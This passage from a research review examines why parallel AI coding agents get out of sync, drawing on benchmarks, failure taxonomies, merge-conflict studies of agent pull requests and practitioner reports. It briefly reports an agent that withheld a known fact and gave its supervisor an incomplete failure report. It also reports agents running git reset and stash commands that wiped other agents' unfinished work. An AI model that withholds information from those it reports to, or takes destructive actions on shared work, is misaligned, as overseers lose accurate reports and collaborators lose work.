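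These agents' copies of the project matched exactly, so they were not out of sync in the usual sense. The same problem can occur in a document that merges automatically, where all the replicas can match and still be wrong. Sharing code quickly is useful only if someone also checks that the shared code still contains both features.

The lead agent took on that job in the third arrangement. Conflicts arose in 79% of those runs, and the lead turned most of them into successes. A broken or incomplete combined patch caused 87% of these teams' failures. The project team concludes that the difficulty in both arrangements was combining the features rather than building them.

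#### Agents that don't know about each other

CooperBench agents know from the start that they have a partner, but in many real projects, developers give their agents tasks without knowing what anyone else has requested. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of requests for this situation. In 70 pairs, the features must share an interface; for example, one function must return data in the form that another expects. In the other 85, both requests change the same code in ways that conflict unless someone designs a solution for both.

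A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86% of the shared-interface tasks and 62% of the clashing ones. Two agents working in parallel without knowing about each other solved 57% and 16%. Much of the drop on clashing tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They kept a clashing pair only if correct solutions to its two requests failed when merged, so agents unaware of each other had little chance of succeeding.

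Telling an agent that it had a partner made no significant difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right subjects, including the code they shared. But they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then built something else. The CooperBench agents, using models about a year older, had done much the same.

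Pairs did better when they took turns, with one agent finishing before the other started and leaving its code in the same workspace. They succeeded in about half of the cases, still less often than a single agent with both requests. The second agent could read its partner's code instead of relying on a message about it. However, one agent has to wait for the other, which the researchers point out becomes impractical with many agents.

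## Failures counted in run logs and public repositories

SyncBench, SWE-Touch and CooperBench put agents in situations designed to test them, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents get out of sync elsewhere. Other researchers count failures in records of what agents did. Some use logs of multi-agent runs, which contain the agents' messages and tool calls, and others use public code repositories, which show whether the agents' changes conflict.

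### MAST: labelling failures in run logs

MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Yang and colleagues cite, lists 14 failure modes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from logs of more than 150 runs of five systems. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate a software company whose agents play different roles. The other three repaired code, operated apps such as Gmail and Spotify, or solved maths problems. The researchers named problems as they came across them, then merged, split and redefined the categories until they could apply them consistently.

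To test the list, three annotators labelled the same runs independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.24 on the first five runs. After the annotators rewrote the definitions, it rose to 0.92 on five new runs and was 0.84 on another five. The average of these two results is the 0.88 that the paper reports, which is strong agreement but covers just ten runs. The annotators also reached 0.79 on runs of Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems that had not been used to develop the list and that brought the number of frameworks to seven.

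The logs average more than 15,000 lines, so the team had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label most of them. When o1 was given examples, its agreement with the human annotators (kappa) was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and they had marked 83% of the failures it reported. The October 2025 version of the paper covers 1,642 runs, most of them labelled by a model.

### Where 36.9% and 32.3% come from

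Later papers often quote MAST's figure for "inter-agent misalignment", a category of six failure modes. The figure changed when the dataset grew from about 200 runs in the April 2025 version of the paper to 1,642 in the October version.

| Failure mode | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.98% | 13.20% |
| Agent doesn't ask for clarification | 11.65% | 6.80% |
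| Agent drifts away from the task | 7.15% | 7.40% |
| Conversation restarts without reason | 2.33% | 2.20% |
| Agent withholds information | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Agent ignores another agent's input | 0.17% | 1.90% |
| **Total** | **36.94%** | **32.35%** |

The 36.9% in Yang and colleagues' paper is the April figure, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also quotes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 32.3% and describes it as the rate in its own agents' runs. But its figures for the individual modes match MAST's October figures, so they probably come from there. A diagram in the April paper has a third figure, 31.41%, apparently left over from an earlier count. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks for multi-agent systems, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because they differ between versions.

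All these percentages are shares of the failure labels, which is why the three MAST categories add up to 100%. One run can have several labels, so 32.3% is not the share of runs, or of failed runs, in which agents were misaligned.

Stale state accounts for much less than the category's total. None of the six modes requires an agent to have missed a change, and the largest, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur with only one agent. The two closest to stale state are withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, since either can leave an agent acting on an outdated picture. Together they make up 1.8% of the labels in April, 2.8% in October and 10.7% in the leftover diagram, so even this small share depends heavily on which runs the researchers include and how they label them.

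The paper's example of withheld information involves no change either. A supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent has read that the username must be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway and reports only that the login details are wrong. The supervisor's belief was false from the start, so there was no missed update to find by rereading a shared file. Cemri and colleagues also warn that several causes can produce the same symptom. An agent may lack a fact because its partner withheld it, because the agent ignored the message, or because the message dropped out of the agent's context. The CooperBench failures that were read by hand posed the same difficulty.

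The number of failures found also depends on which systems are sampled. Khan searched 600 of the MAST logs and found no stale reads, but 585 of those logs came from four frameworks. Khan attributes the result to the frameworks' design, because agents that work in turns or never change the same item have little chance to act on each other's outdated values. To test this, Khan examined 16 common ways of arranging a team of agents. In six, one agent can read a shared item in the same step in which another writes it. When the agents ran simultaneously, these six produced a stale read in all 20 runs with each of three models, and the other ten produced none.

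These runs forced the agents to overlap, so they show where stale reads can occur but not how often. Still, a sample of mostly turn-taking systems can't show how common the problem is among coding agents that work side by side. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also notes that the systems in MAST share a workspace and a central coordinator, and that some of MAST's failure modes, including the restarted conversation, don't arise when every agent keeps its own context. MAST's cases remain useful as examples of agents misjudging each other, and *ToMAS* (2026) has turned 39 of them into test questions.

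### Pull requests that conflict with the project

Coding agents leave a public record on GitHub in their pull requests. A pull request proposes to merge one branch into another, usually the project's main branch, and stays open until someone merges or closes it. The AIDev dataset lists more than 900,000 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) merged each of 107,026 pull requests from AI agents with its target branch and counted a conflict whenever Git reported one. It found conflicts in 29,609 of them, or 27.67%. The conflicting and clean pull requests add up to 1,493 fewer than the total, and excluding this unexplained remainder would raise the rate to 28.1%. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in no more than two files, but the average was 4.4 files and 540 lines because a few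 were very large.

The 27.67% conflict rate is raised by the sample, which contains only unmerged pull requests. Git can't complete a merge until someone has resolved the conflicts, so merged pull requests had none left. Only 142,652 of the 932,791 pull requests in AIDev passed the filter. If none of the others conflicted, the rate for the whole dataset would be about 4%. The share that conflicted at some point must be higher, since people resolve some conflicts before merging, but 27.67% is not an estimate of the chance that an agent's pull request will conflict.

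Codex had the highest conflict rate, at 32.3%, and Copilot the lowest, at 15.4%. Ogenrwot and Businge take this as a sign that the likelihood of conflict depends on the AI system, but the same filter complicates the comparison. If a project quickly merges most of a product's pull requests, those left over may be mainly abandoned ones. Larger pull requests also conflicted more often, with a rate of 9.9% for those with about two changed lines and nearly 30% for those with about 25.

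The conflicting change on the target branch may come from a person or another agent, so the study measures how often an agent's unmerged branch has fallen behind the project, not how often two agents collide.

### Pull requests open at the same time

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged agents' pull requests with each other. They used a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Two pull requests count as a pair if they were open in the same repository at the same time. There were 580,913 pairs, and 79.4% of the pull requests belonged to at least one. In 99.5% of the pairs, both pull requests came from the same product.

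Two pull requests can overlap in this sense even if the agents weren't working at the same time, because a pull request still counts as active while it waits for review, which can take days after the agent has finished.

Ten repositories supplied 91.4% of all pairs. To keep them from dominating the results, the researchers tested one same-product pair from each of 625 repositories and one mixed pair from each of the 122 repositories that had any. Git could merge or reject 716 of these 747 pairs. It reported a conflict in 119 of 601 same-product pairs (19.8%) and in 48 of 115 mixed pairs (41.7%).

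In 26.8% of these conflicts, one side had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15.1% both had created the same file with different contents. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents lack even basic awareness of each other.

The difference between same-product and mixed pairs is less certain than it first appeared. Three months later, the same researchers compared the two kinds of pair within the same repositories in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026). In the 60 repositories that had both, 17 same-product pairs and 26 mixed pairs conflicted. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers no longer claim that combining products causes more conflicts.

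### Conflicts without a shared file

The follow-up also tested the common shortcut of treating a pair of pull requests as safe if they change no files in common. Subramanian and colleagues compared the lists of changed files with the results of actual Git merges for 715 pairs, without compiling the code or running tests. Of the 167 pairs that conflicted, 79 (47.3%) had no changed file in common.

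This happens because the two methods start from different points. Suppose agent A starts a branch on Monday and edits `utils.py`. On Wednesday someone else changes the same lines on the main branch. Agent B starts a branch on Thursday and edits only `main.py`. The two pull requests list different files, but when Git merges the branches, it compares each with their last common version, which is Monday's. B's branch includes Wednesday's change to `utils.py`, which conflicts with A's edit.

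In this example, A's branch is behind the main branch and would conflict with it even if B didn't exist, and B's edits don't clash with A's. To see whether the real cases were similar, the researchers tried to apply both agents' own edits to a common starting version. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. It failed for the other 31, so their cause is unclear. The data also doesn't include the state of the main branch at the time, so nobody can tell how many of the pull requests already conflicted with it. Much of what looks like a clash between two agents may be a conflict between one agent's branch and a project that has since changed, which is the kind Ogenrwot and Businge counted.

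#### Which pairs to check first

A project with many open pull requests has far more pairs to check for conflicts, so it may want to start with the riskiest. The follow-up found that branch history predicts conflicts much better than file lists. A simple rule flags a pair if both branches differ from their last common version in at least one of the same files, whoever made the changes. This rule caught 94.9% of the conflicts in a test set of 497 pairs from repositories not used to fit the study's statistical models. Two of these models, which also used details such as the age of each branch, ranked the pairs by risk. Checking the top third of the ranking found 81% of the conflicts with one model and 83% with the other.

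Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model given only the file lists and not the history, detected 92% of the conflicts between pull requests that shared a file, but only 2 of the 79 conflicts between pull requests that shared none.

For a plain merge, however, the ranking is unnecessary because Git checks each pair in a median of 0.02 seconds. Subramanian and colleagues therefore recommend checking every pair. Ranking could save time where the check is slow, such as building the merged program and running all its tests, but they did not try it with such checks. A low score also does not justify skipping an important check, especially since the history data was incomplete for some pairs.

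### How the choice of pairs changes the rate

Combining figures from the two pair studies gives very different conflict rates for much the same population of pull requests.

| Pairs counted | Calculation | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tested pairs | 167 of 716 | 23.3% |
| Tested pairs, weighted by how common each kind is | 99.5% × 19.8% + 0.5% × 41.7% | 19.9% |
| Tested pairs, counting only conflicts with a changed file in common | 88 of 715 | 12.3% |
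| Pairs that share a source file and were both merged later | 1,252 of 5,936 | 21.1% |
| All pairs open at the same time (estimate) | 7.38% × 21.1% | 1.6% |

The first rate overestimates the rate for ordinary pairs because mixed pairs make up 16% of the sample but only 0.5% of the population. Weighting corrects for this. Excluding conflicts without a shared file then removes many cases in which one branch was simply behind, although some of the remaining 88 conflicts may have the same cause.

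The last row gives an estimated rate for all pairs, not just one or two per repository. Of 577,045 pairs with complete file lists, 7.38% had a changed file in common. If these pairs conflicted as often as the merged pairs in the row above, about 1.6% of all pairs would conflict over a shared file. This estimate is rough because a third of the overlapping pairs share only files such as documentation and settings, which may conflict at a different rate. The estimate is probably far below 12.3% because the ten busiest repositories dominate when every pair is counted, and most of their pull requests change different files.

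A rate of 1.6% per pair can still produce many conflicts. Each overlapping pull request was open at the same time as about 44 others on average, which would give it about 0.7 conflicts, though the busiest repositories push up this average too. The rates per repository are more relevant to someone who runs one or two agents on an ordinary project. In a project with hundreds of open pull requests, the number of conflicts per pull request gives a better idea of the work involved.

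### What merges leave out

Counts from public repositories can show how often agents' branches collide in real projects, which no benchmark can. They can't show how often a clean merge hides a semantic conflict, such as the one over the renamed function in `utils.py`, or how often agents duplicate each other's work. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of them had no changed file in common. Similar titles don't prove that two agents did the same job, but comparing changed files would miss most of the cases in which they did.

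Textual conflicts also vary in how much trouble they cause. In a pilot with 162 conflicting pairs, the researchers compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the text the project eventually adopted. In 76.2% of them, the adopted text matched one side's version or both versions placed together, and the rest needed new text.

The result of a merge doesn't show what an agent believed. An agent may know about a competing change and leave the conflict for a maintainer to resolve. It may also have finished before the other change existed, so that its picture of the project was correct while it was working. To tell whether an agent was out of sync, we need a record of what it read and when.

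### User changes in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. The logs include the agent's tool calls, and each session is linked to the code the developer committed to Git, with every line attributed to the agent or the user.

Tan and colleagues justified SWE-Touch using a count in which users made at least some of the changes in 59.0% of the sessions. The categories in Baumann and colleagues give almost the same figure. Users wrote all the saved code in 25.0% of sessions and shared the writing with the agent in 33.9%, a total of 58.9%. In the remaining 41.1%, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code.

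This shows that agents often work on code that someone else is also writing, but not that they miss the other writer's changes. In the sessions where the user wrote all the code, the agent mostly explained code, helped with debugging or ran Git commands. The attribution is also based on the saved code, so it doesn't show whether the user made a change before the agent read the file, while it was working or after it had finished.

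An agent's context can also go out of date when users discard code it wrote, because the discarded code stays in the context if the agent continues. Users discarded 29.8% of the code that agents wrote.

The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Their habits are also changing quickly. The agent wrote practically all the code in under 20% of sessions in February 2026 but in more than half in recent months, so fewer sessions now include much user-written code.

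## Reports from people who run several agents at once

Logs and repositories seldom show why a team's agents got in each other's way, or what the team did about it. Several people who ran many agents on one project published these details in 2026. They rarely had a control group and often changed several things at once, so their accounts are weak evidence about which fix worked. Most of them work for companies that sell models or coding tools, and companies have more reason to publish projects that succeeded. They can also describe only the failures they noticed, so a mismatch as hard to notice as the one in the canary case would probably never appear in such a report.

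### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic from early 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished a task, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and removed its claim. The agents could communicate only through progress notes in the repository, and none of them directed the others.

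This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini doesn't explain why the claims failed to prevent this.

The solution was to give the agents different bugs. GCC, an established compiler, builds the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the agents' compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files, and the program could narrow down which by recompiling some of them with GCC. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. The method requires an existing program that does the same job, and most new software has no such counterpart.

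### Locks that agents had to manage

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had less success with having agents claim tasks. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how Cursor's agents built a web browser from scratch. At first, all the agents had equal status. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and they had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more detailed instructions did not help.

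This is mainly evidence against making agents manage locks themselves, since software could take and release locks for them without relying on the agents to remember. Carlini's agents had an easier job because Git checked their claims, and a forgotten claim would block only one task instead of the whole team.

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin attributes this caution to the lack of a hierarchy. After several more attempts, Cursor adopted a design in which planner agents divide the goal into tasks and write no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, without contacting other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task.

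The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying the browser "kind of works".

Even with planners, Cursor's agents sometimes all tried to fix the same bug. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the system, and many agents interfered with each other's changes while trying to fix it. Cursor then allowed a small, steady number of errors, which other agents would soon fix.

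Copies of one model are prone to conflicts because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 created a branch named `mvp-game-loop`.

### Shared files and merge conflicts

Agents that share one working copy can destroy each other's unfinished work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated 1,448 files of Bun, an Anthropic-owned program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. About two minutes after the start, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, and another ran `git stash pop`, which restores them. An agent then ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Each command affected every agent's files.

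Giving every agent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead banned these commands and any other Git command that didn't commit a specific file. Sumner later used four worktrees with 16 agents in each. The job suited this arrangement because it could be divided by file, with one agent writing to each.

When agents work in separate copies, conflicts arise when the copies are merged. Carlini reports that conflicts were frequent but that Claude could resolve them. In January, Lin also thought Cursor's workers could handle conflicts. Cursor had removed an agent that combined everyone's work because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. By July, Lin had changed this view, reporting in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers are bad at resolving conflicts and usually overwrite the other change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts for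 them.

Both assessments could be right, since some of the later runs used cheaper models as workers. But Lin had also said in January that hundreds of workers ran "with minimal conflicts". In a later test with a different model and project, however, Cursor's old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours. Claims that agents merge their work smoothly are weak evidence unless someone has counted the conflicts.

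Some newer models avoid conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, using a shared forum and repository. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their pull requests often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. All the games were bad, even when agents merged most of their work.

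Anthropic also tried instructions that assigned roles to the agents or made one of them chief executive, but these made little difference. This casts some doubt on Lin's view that a hierarchy solved most of Cursor's coordination problems, although Cursor built its hierarchy into the software, while Anthropic only described one in the prompt.

### When planners disagree

A merge can't settle a disagreement about design. In Cursor's system, planners that were unaware of each other sometimes built the same thing in different ways. Others were aware of each other and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files.

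Cursor now has agents record design decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document that records it, and the compiler checks that reference. When two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the result is propagated to the affected code through the references.

An agent may also change core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relies on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents working on it find the comment and adapt. Agent A would have learned from such a comment why `f_A` had disappeared. But the method only works when the change causes an error, so it would not have caught the wrong default value in CooperBench's `groupby` task, where the code runs with either default.

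To test these and other changes, Cursor had its old and new systems build a version of the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both used the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. The table compares the two Grok 4.5 runs. Cursor stopped the old system's run before it reached two hours.

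| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The fall in conflicts looks smaller when measured per commit. The old system had about one conflict per commit. If the new one kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits and had at most one conflict for every two. Unless the true number of conflicts was far below 1,000, most of the drop came from making fewer commits. Making fewer commits may still be an improvement, since the old system had three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language.

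Of these accounts, Cursor's comes closest to a controlled comparison. But Cursor changed its version control, merging, design documents and reviews together, so the result can't show which change mattered. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, groups of agents are now a core part of its product.

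### Records that don't match

*Field Notes From an Eng Manager Building Her First Autonomous Agent System* (Cass, 2026) describes a team of 11 agents that worked on personal projects for 18 days before Cass abandoned the system. The agents claimed tasks from a shared plan and announced each claim on a message channel, and Cass credits this practice with preventing duplicate work. They completed 396 of 432 tasks.

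The system's records described safeguards that did not exist. A configuration file referred to a timer that was supposed to start the agent handling Cass's messages, but there was no such timer, and the agent was down for more than 28 hours. The documents also set a memory limit that nothing enforced. When 13 sessions started at once, they used up the available memory and Cass's usage allowance, and the system was down for a day. Like the supervisor's belief in MAST's login example, these records may have been wrong from the start, rather than made wrong by a change that someone missed.

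Cass's account is valuable because few people publish a detailed history of a project they gave up. Taken alone, the 92% completion rate would have looked like success.

Copies of a document can cause trouble even if the original was correct. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents on separate machines that controlled lights, switches and other household devices. The agents had no shared files, so they sent each other full task descriptions in messages. They changed their copies independently, and within minutes the copies no longer matched, but nothing warned the agents. One agent took part in an experiment through the message system while its session in the chat app Telegram had no record of it.

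The team responded by adding a Git repository as the official record. It shows who made each change, and an agent can compare the version it started from with the latest one to see whether its information is out of date. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how often the copies diverged before or after this change, so its effect is unknown.

### How developers divide the work

Most developers run far fewer agents than Cursor or Anthropic. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organization who regularly ran several coding sessions at once, most often three. Eleven divided the code and tasks so agents would not touch each other's output. Two went further and kept agents in separate projects, while one accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts later.

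Long and colleagues conclude that misjudging how to divide work among agents wastes time, but their evidence is the experience of one participant, a developer who found that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help people plan and supervise the agents' work. A language model looks for tasks that would change the same file or depend on each other's results, and proposes an order for them. The tool also logs each session and shows which agents have finished or need an answer.

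Sixteen developers at the company tested the tool, 14 of whom had previously experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. Each had 20 minutes for each of two small projects, one with the tool and one with an ordinary coding assistant. They completed an average of 5.69 of six tasks with the tool and 4.19 without it. They also rated overlap between agents lower with the tool (2.13 versus 3.06 on a seven-point scale), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

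Participants did not have to merge or review any code, the stage at which a bad division of work does the most harm. The researchers checked that each reported task had led to a change in the code, which is weaker evidence of success than checking that all the changes worked together. Better planning may not explain the whole gain, since the dashboard also helped participants notice when an agent was waiting.

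### Problems and fixes in common

Duplicated work and overwritten changes come up repeatedly in these accounts. Teams usually responded by giving each agent its own task and, where possible, its own copy of the code. They disagreed about who should handle merges and whether agents need a leader. Carlini's agents had no leader and still produced a working compiler.

The agreement on separate tasks and copies is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic and used Claude Code. Separate branches and worktrees are also standard tools for programmers, so the teams may have adopted them without comparing them with alternatives.

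Two less obvious similarities are more likely to reflect independent discoveries. Carlini and Lin both found that agents pile up when one bug blocks them all, and both let agents work past the bug, Carlini by using GCC and Lin by tolerating errors. Cursor and the home-automation team both introduced an official record of what had been agreed and a way to detect work based on an older version of it.

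## Trials of separate workspaces, task ordering and merging

Carlini and Lin gave every agent its own copy of the code, but neither ran the same job without the copies, so we can't tell how much the copies helped. Several controlled trials come closer to measuring this. They test an approach borrowed from human software teams, in which each agent works in its own copy of the project and starts a task only when the code it depends on is finished. The agent tests its changes, and the system merges them into the main version. Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other's unfinished work, and the ordering lets them read finished code instead of guessing what a partner will write. Copies alone are not enough, since the agents in CooperBench had separate workspaces too.

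### CAID: a manager and its engineers

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a system called CAID in which one agent, the manager, gives work to several others, the engineers. A run has these steps:

1. The manager explores the project, makes sure it runs and adds placeholders for missing functions. It commits this version to the main branch, so all the engineers start from the same code.
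2. The manager draws up a dependency graph, which records which parts of the project need which others. For a Python library, it reads the import statements and checks which files each test uses. A part is ready for work only when everything it depends on is in the main branch.
3. The manager divides the work into at most as many groups as there are engineers. Files that depend heavily on each other go to the same engineer. Each assignment names the file, the functions to write and what they should do.
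4. Each engineer works in its own worktree. Some files that everyone uses, such as `__init__.py`, are off limits.
5. The engineer runs the relevant tests, fixes any failures and commits its work. The manager then merges the branch into the main one.
6. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer whose commit caused it brings the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits again.
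7. The manager updates the graph and gives the engineer another task that is ready, or leaves it idle.

In the renaming case, this order could have made agent A wait for agent B to finish with `utils.py` before starting on `main.py`. A would then have seen `func_A` from the start.

Step 6 is the opposite of Cursor's eventual approach, in which a neutral agent resolves conflicts. Geng and Neubig did not compare the two.

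### Worktrees compared with instructions

CAID's central experiment uses two benchmarks to separate the effect of the worktrees from the effect of dividing the work. In Commit0-Lite, agents write the function bodies that were removed from 16 Python libraries, and the score is the average share of tests passed. In PaperBench, agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and a language model grades the code.

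All the runs in this comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Engineers in one workspace, told to keep apart | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Engineers in worktrees | 59.1% | 63.3% |

In the shared workspace, the manager assigned different files to the engineers and warned them not to interfere with each other. This helped on Commit0-Lite but not on PaperBench. Geng and Neubig attribute the difference to how much structure the manager starts with. A Commit0 library already has its files, function names and imports, so the manager can divide the work clearly before anyone starts. In PaperBench, the manager has only a paper and must work out what the program will consist of. The engineers create the files as they go, so they don't know in advance which files they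 will both need, which makes the warning hard to follow.

The worktree teams took slightly fewer steps than the shared-workspace teams on both benchmarks, so extra effort doesn't explain their lead, but chance might explain some of it. The published significance tests compare only CAID with the single agent, and they imply a standard error of about 2 points on Commit0-Lite and 3.4 on PaperBench. If the other differences vary as much, chance could easily account for both the 3-point lead of worktrees over instructions on Commit0-Lite and the 1.7-point drop that instructions seemed to cause on PaperBench. The 7.8-point gap between instructions and worktrees on PaperBench is less likely to be due to chance. The evidence for worktrees is therefore strongest on PaperBench, where the structure of the work is unclear at the start.

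The manager's choices can matter as much as the worktrees. In one run on the library minitorch, the manager assigned `autodiff.py`, which many tests need, and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In another run, the manager never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7%. A difference that large on one library moves the average over 16 libraries by 1.6 points, half of the worktrees' lead over instructions.

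### Time, money and team size

CAID raised the average score of all three models that Geng and Neubig tested, but it was slower and more expensive every time.

| Benchmark and model | Gain over one agent | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.0 points | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | +14.7 points | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | +3.6 points | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |
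| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.1 points | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | +25.6 points | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | +7.4 points | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

The 25.6-point gain featured in the abstract is weak evidence about coordination, because MiniMax working alone scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers and almost any second attempt would have helped. With Claude, a single agent did better than CAID on seven of the papers.

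Four engineers working at once take longer than one agent because the manager has to plan first, the team does more work in total, and the merges happen one at a time. Worktrees themselves need not slow anything down. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used them to run four agents on the problem of packing circles into a square. Each agent wrote a complete candidate program and a scorer compared the results, so there was nothing to merge. Ishibashi et al. estimate that the four agents finished 3.2 to 3.9 times faster than one agent would have.

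Adding engineers did not always improve CAID's results. On Commit0-Lite, the score rose when the team grew from two engineers to four and fell when it grew to eight. In the library simpy, four engineers working in separate files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager assigned several of them different functions in the same file, `events.py`, and the team passed 44.3%. On PaperBench, using more than two engineers cost more and barely improved the results.

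Closer supervision seemed to help but took longer. On eight of the libraries, the team reached 60.2% in about an hour when a manager reviewed the code in every round, compared with 55.1% in 37 minutes when the engineers checked their own work, as in the main experiment.

A CAID team also takes far more steps than a single agent, averaging 313 against 85 on Commit0-Lite. To check whether a single agent just needed more steps, Geng and Neubig raised its limit from 100 to 200, which made little difference. But the single agent often declared itself finished before reaching even the lower limit, so a higher one couldn't help in those runs. On PaperBench it used only 67 steps on average. The experiment doesn't show whether a single agent that kept checking its work would have matched the team.

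### Choosing groups by what depends on what

CAID's manager divides the work by judgement. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, turned the choice into a calculation. Their system, Co-Coder, looks for the division P of files among agents with the lowest total cost:

T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P)

W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must happen in sequence. C is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and α is the weight given to those dependencies. Suppose two files take five minutes each. If they are independent, giving them to two agents cuts W from ten minutes to five and adds nothing to C. If one file needs the other, the split adds to C but W stays at ten minutes because the second agent has to wait, so one agent should write both files.

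Co-Coder first has a language model outline the project's files, functions and imports. It then sets aside the files that nearly all the others use, and an algorithm groups the rest by how closely they are connected. An agent can start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are complete.

The trial used GPT-5 mini on 10 small projects from DevEval and 18 larger ones from CodeProjectEval. It also included a version that gave every file its own agent and started all the agents at once.

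| Arrangement | DevEval: tests passed, time, cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed, time, cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8%, 800 s, $0.25 | 20.1%, 2,756 s, $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7%, 806 s, $0.36 | 23.3%, 1,771 s, $1.65 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1%, 442 s, $0.18 | 34.1%, 1,315 s, $0.67 |

When each agent had its own file, the agents wrote mismatched interfaces and had to redo the work, even though they could message each other. Co-Coder was better, faster and cheaper than a single agent, a combination CAID never achieved.

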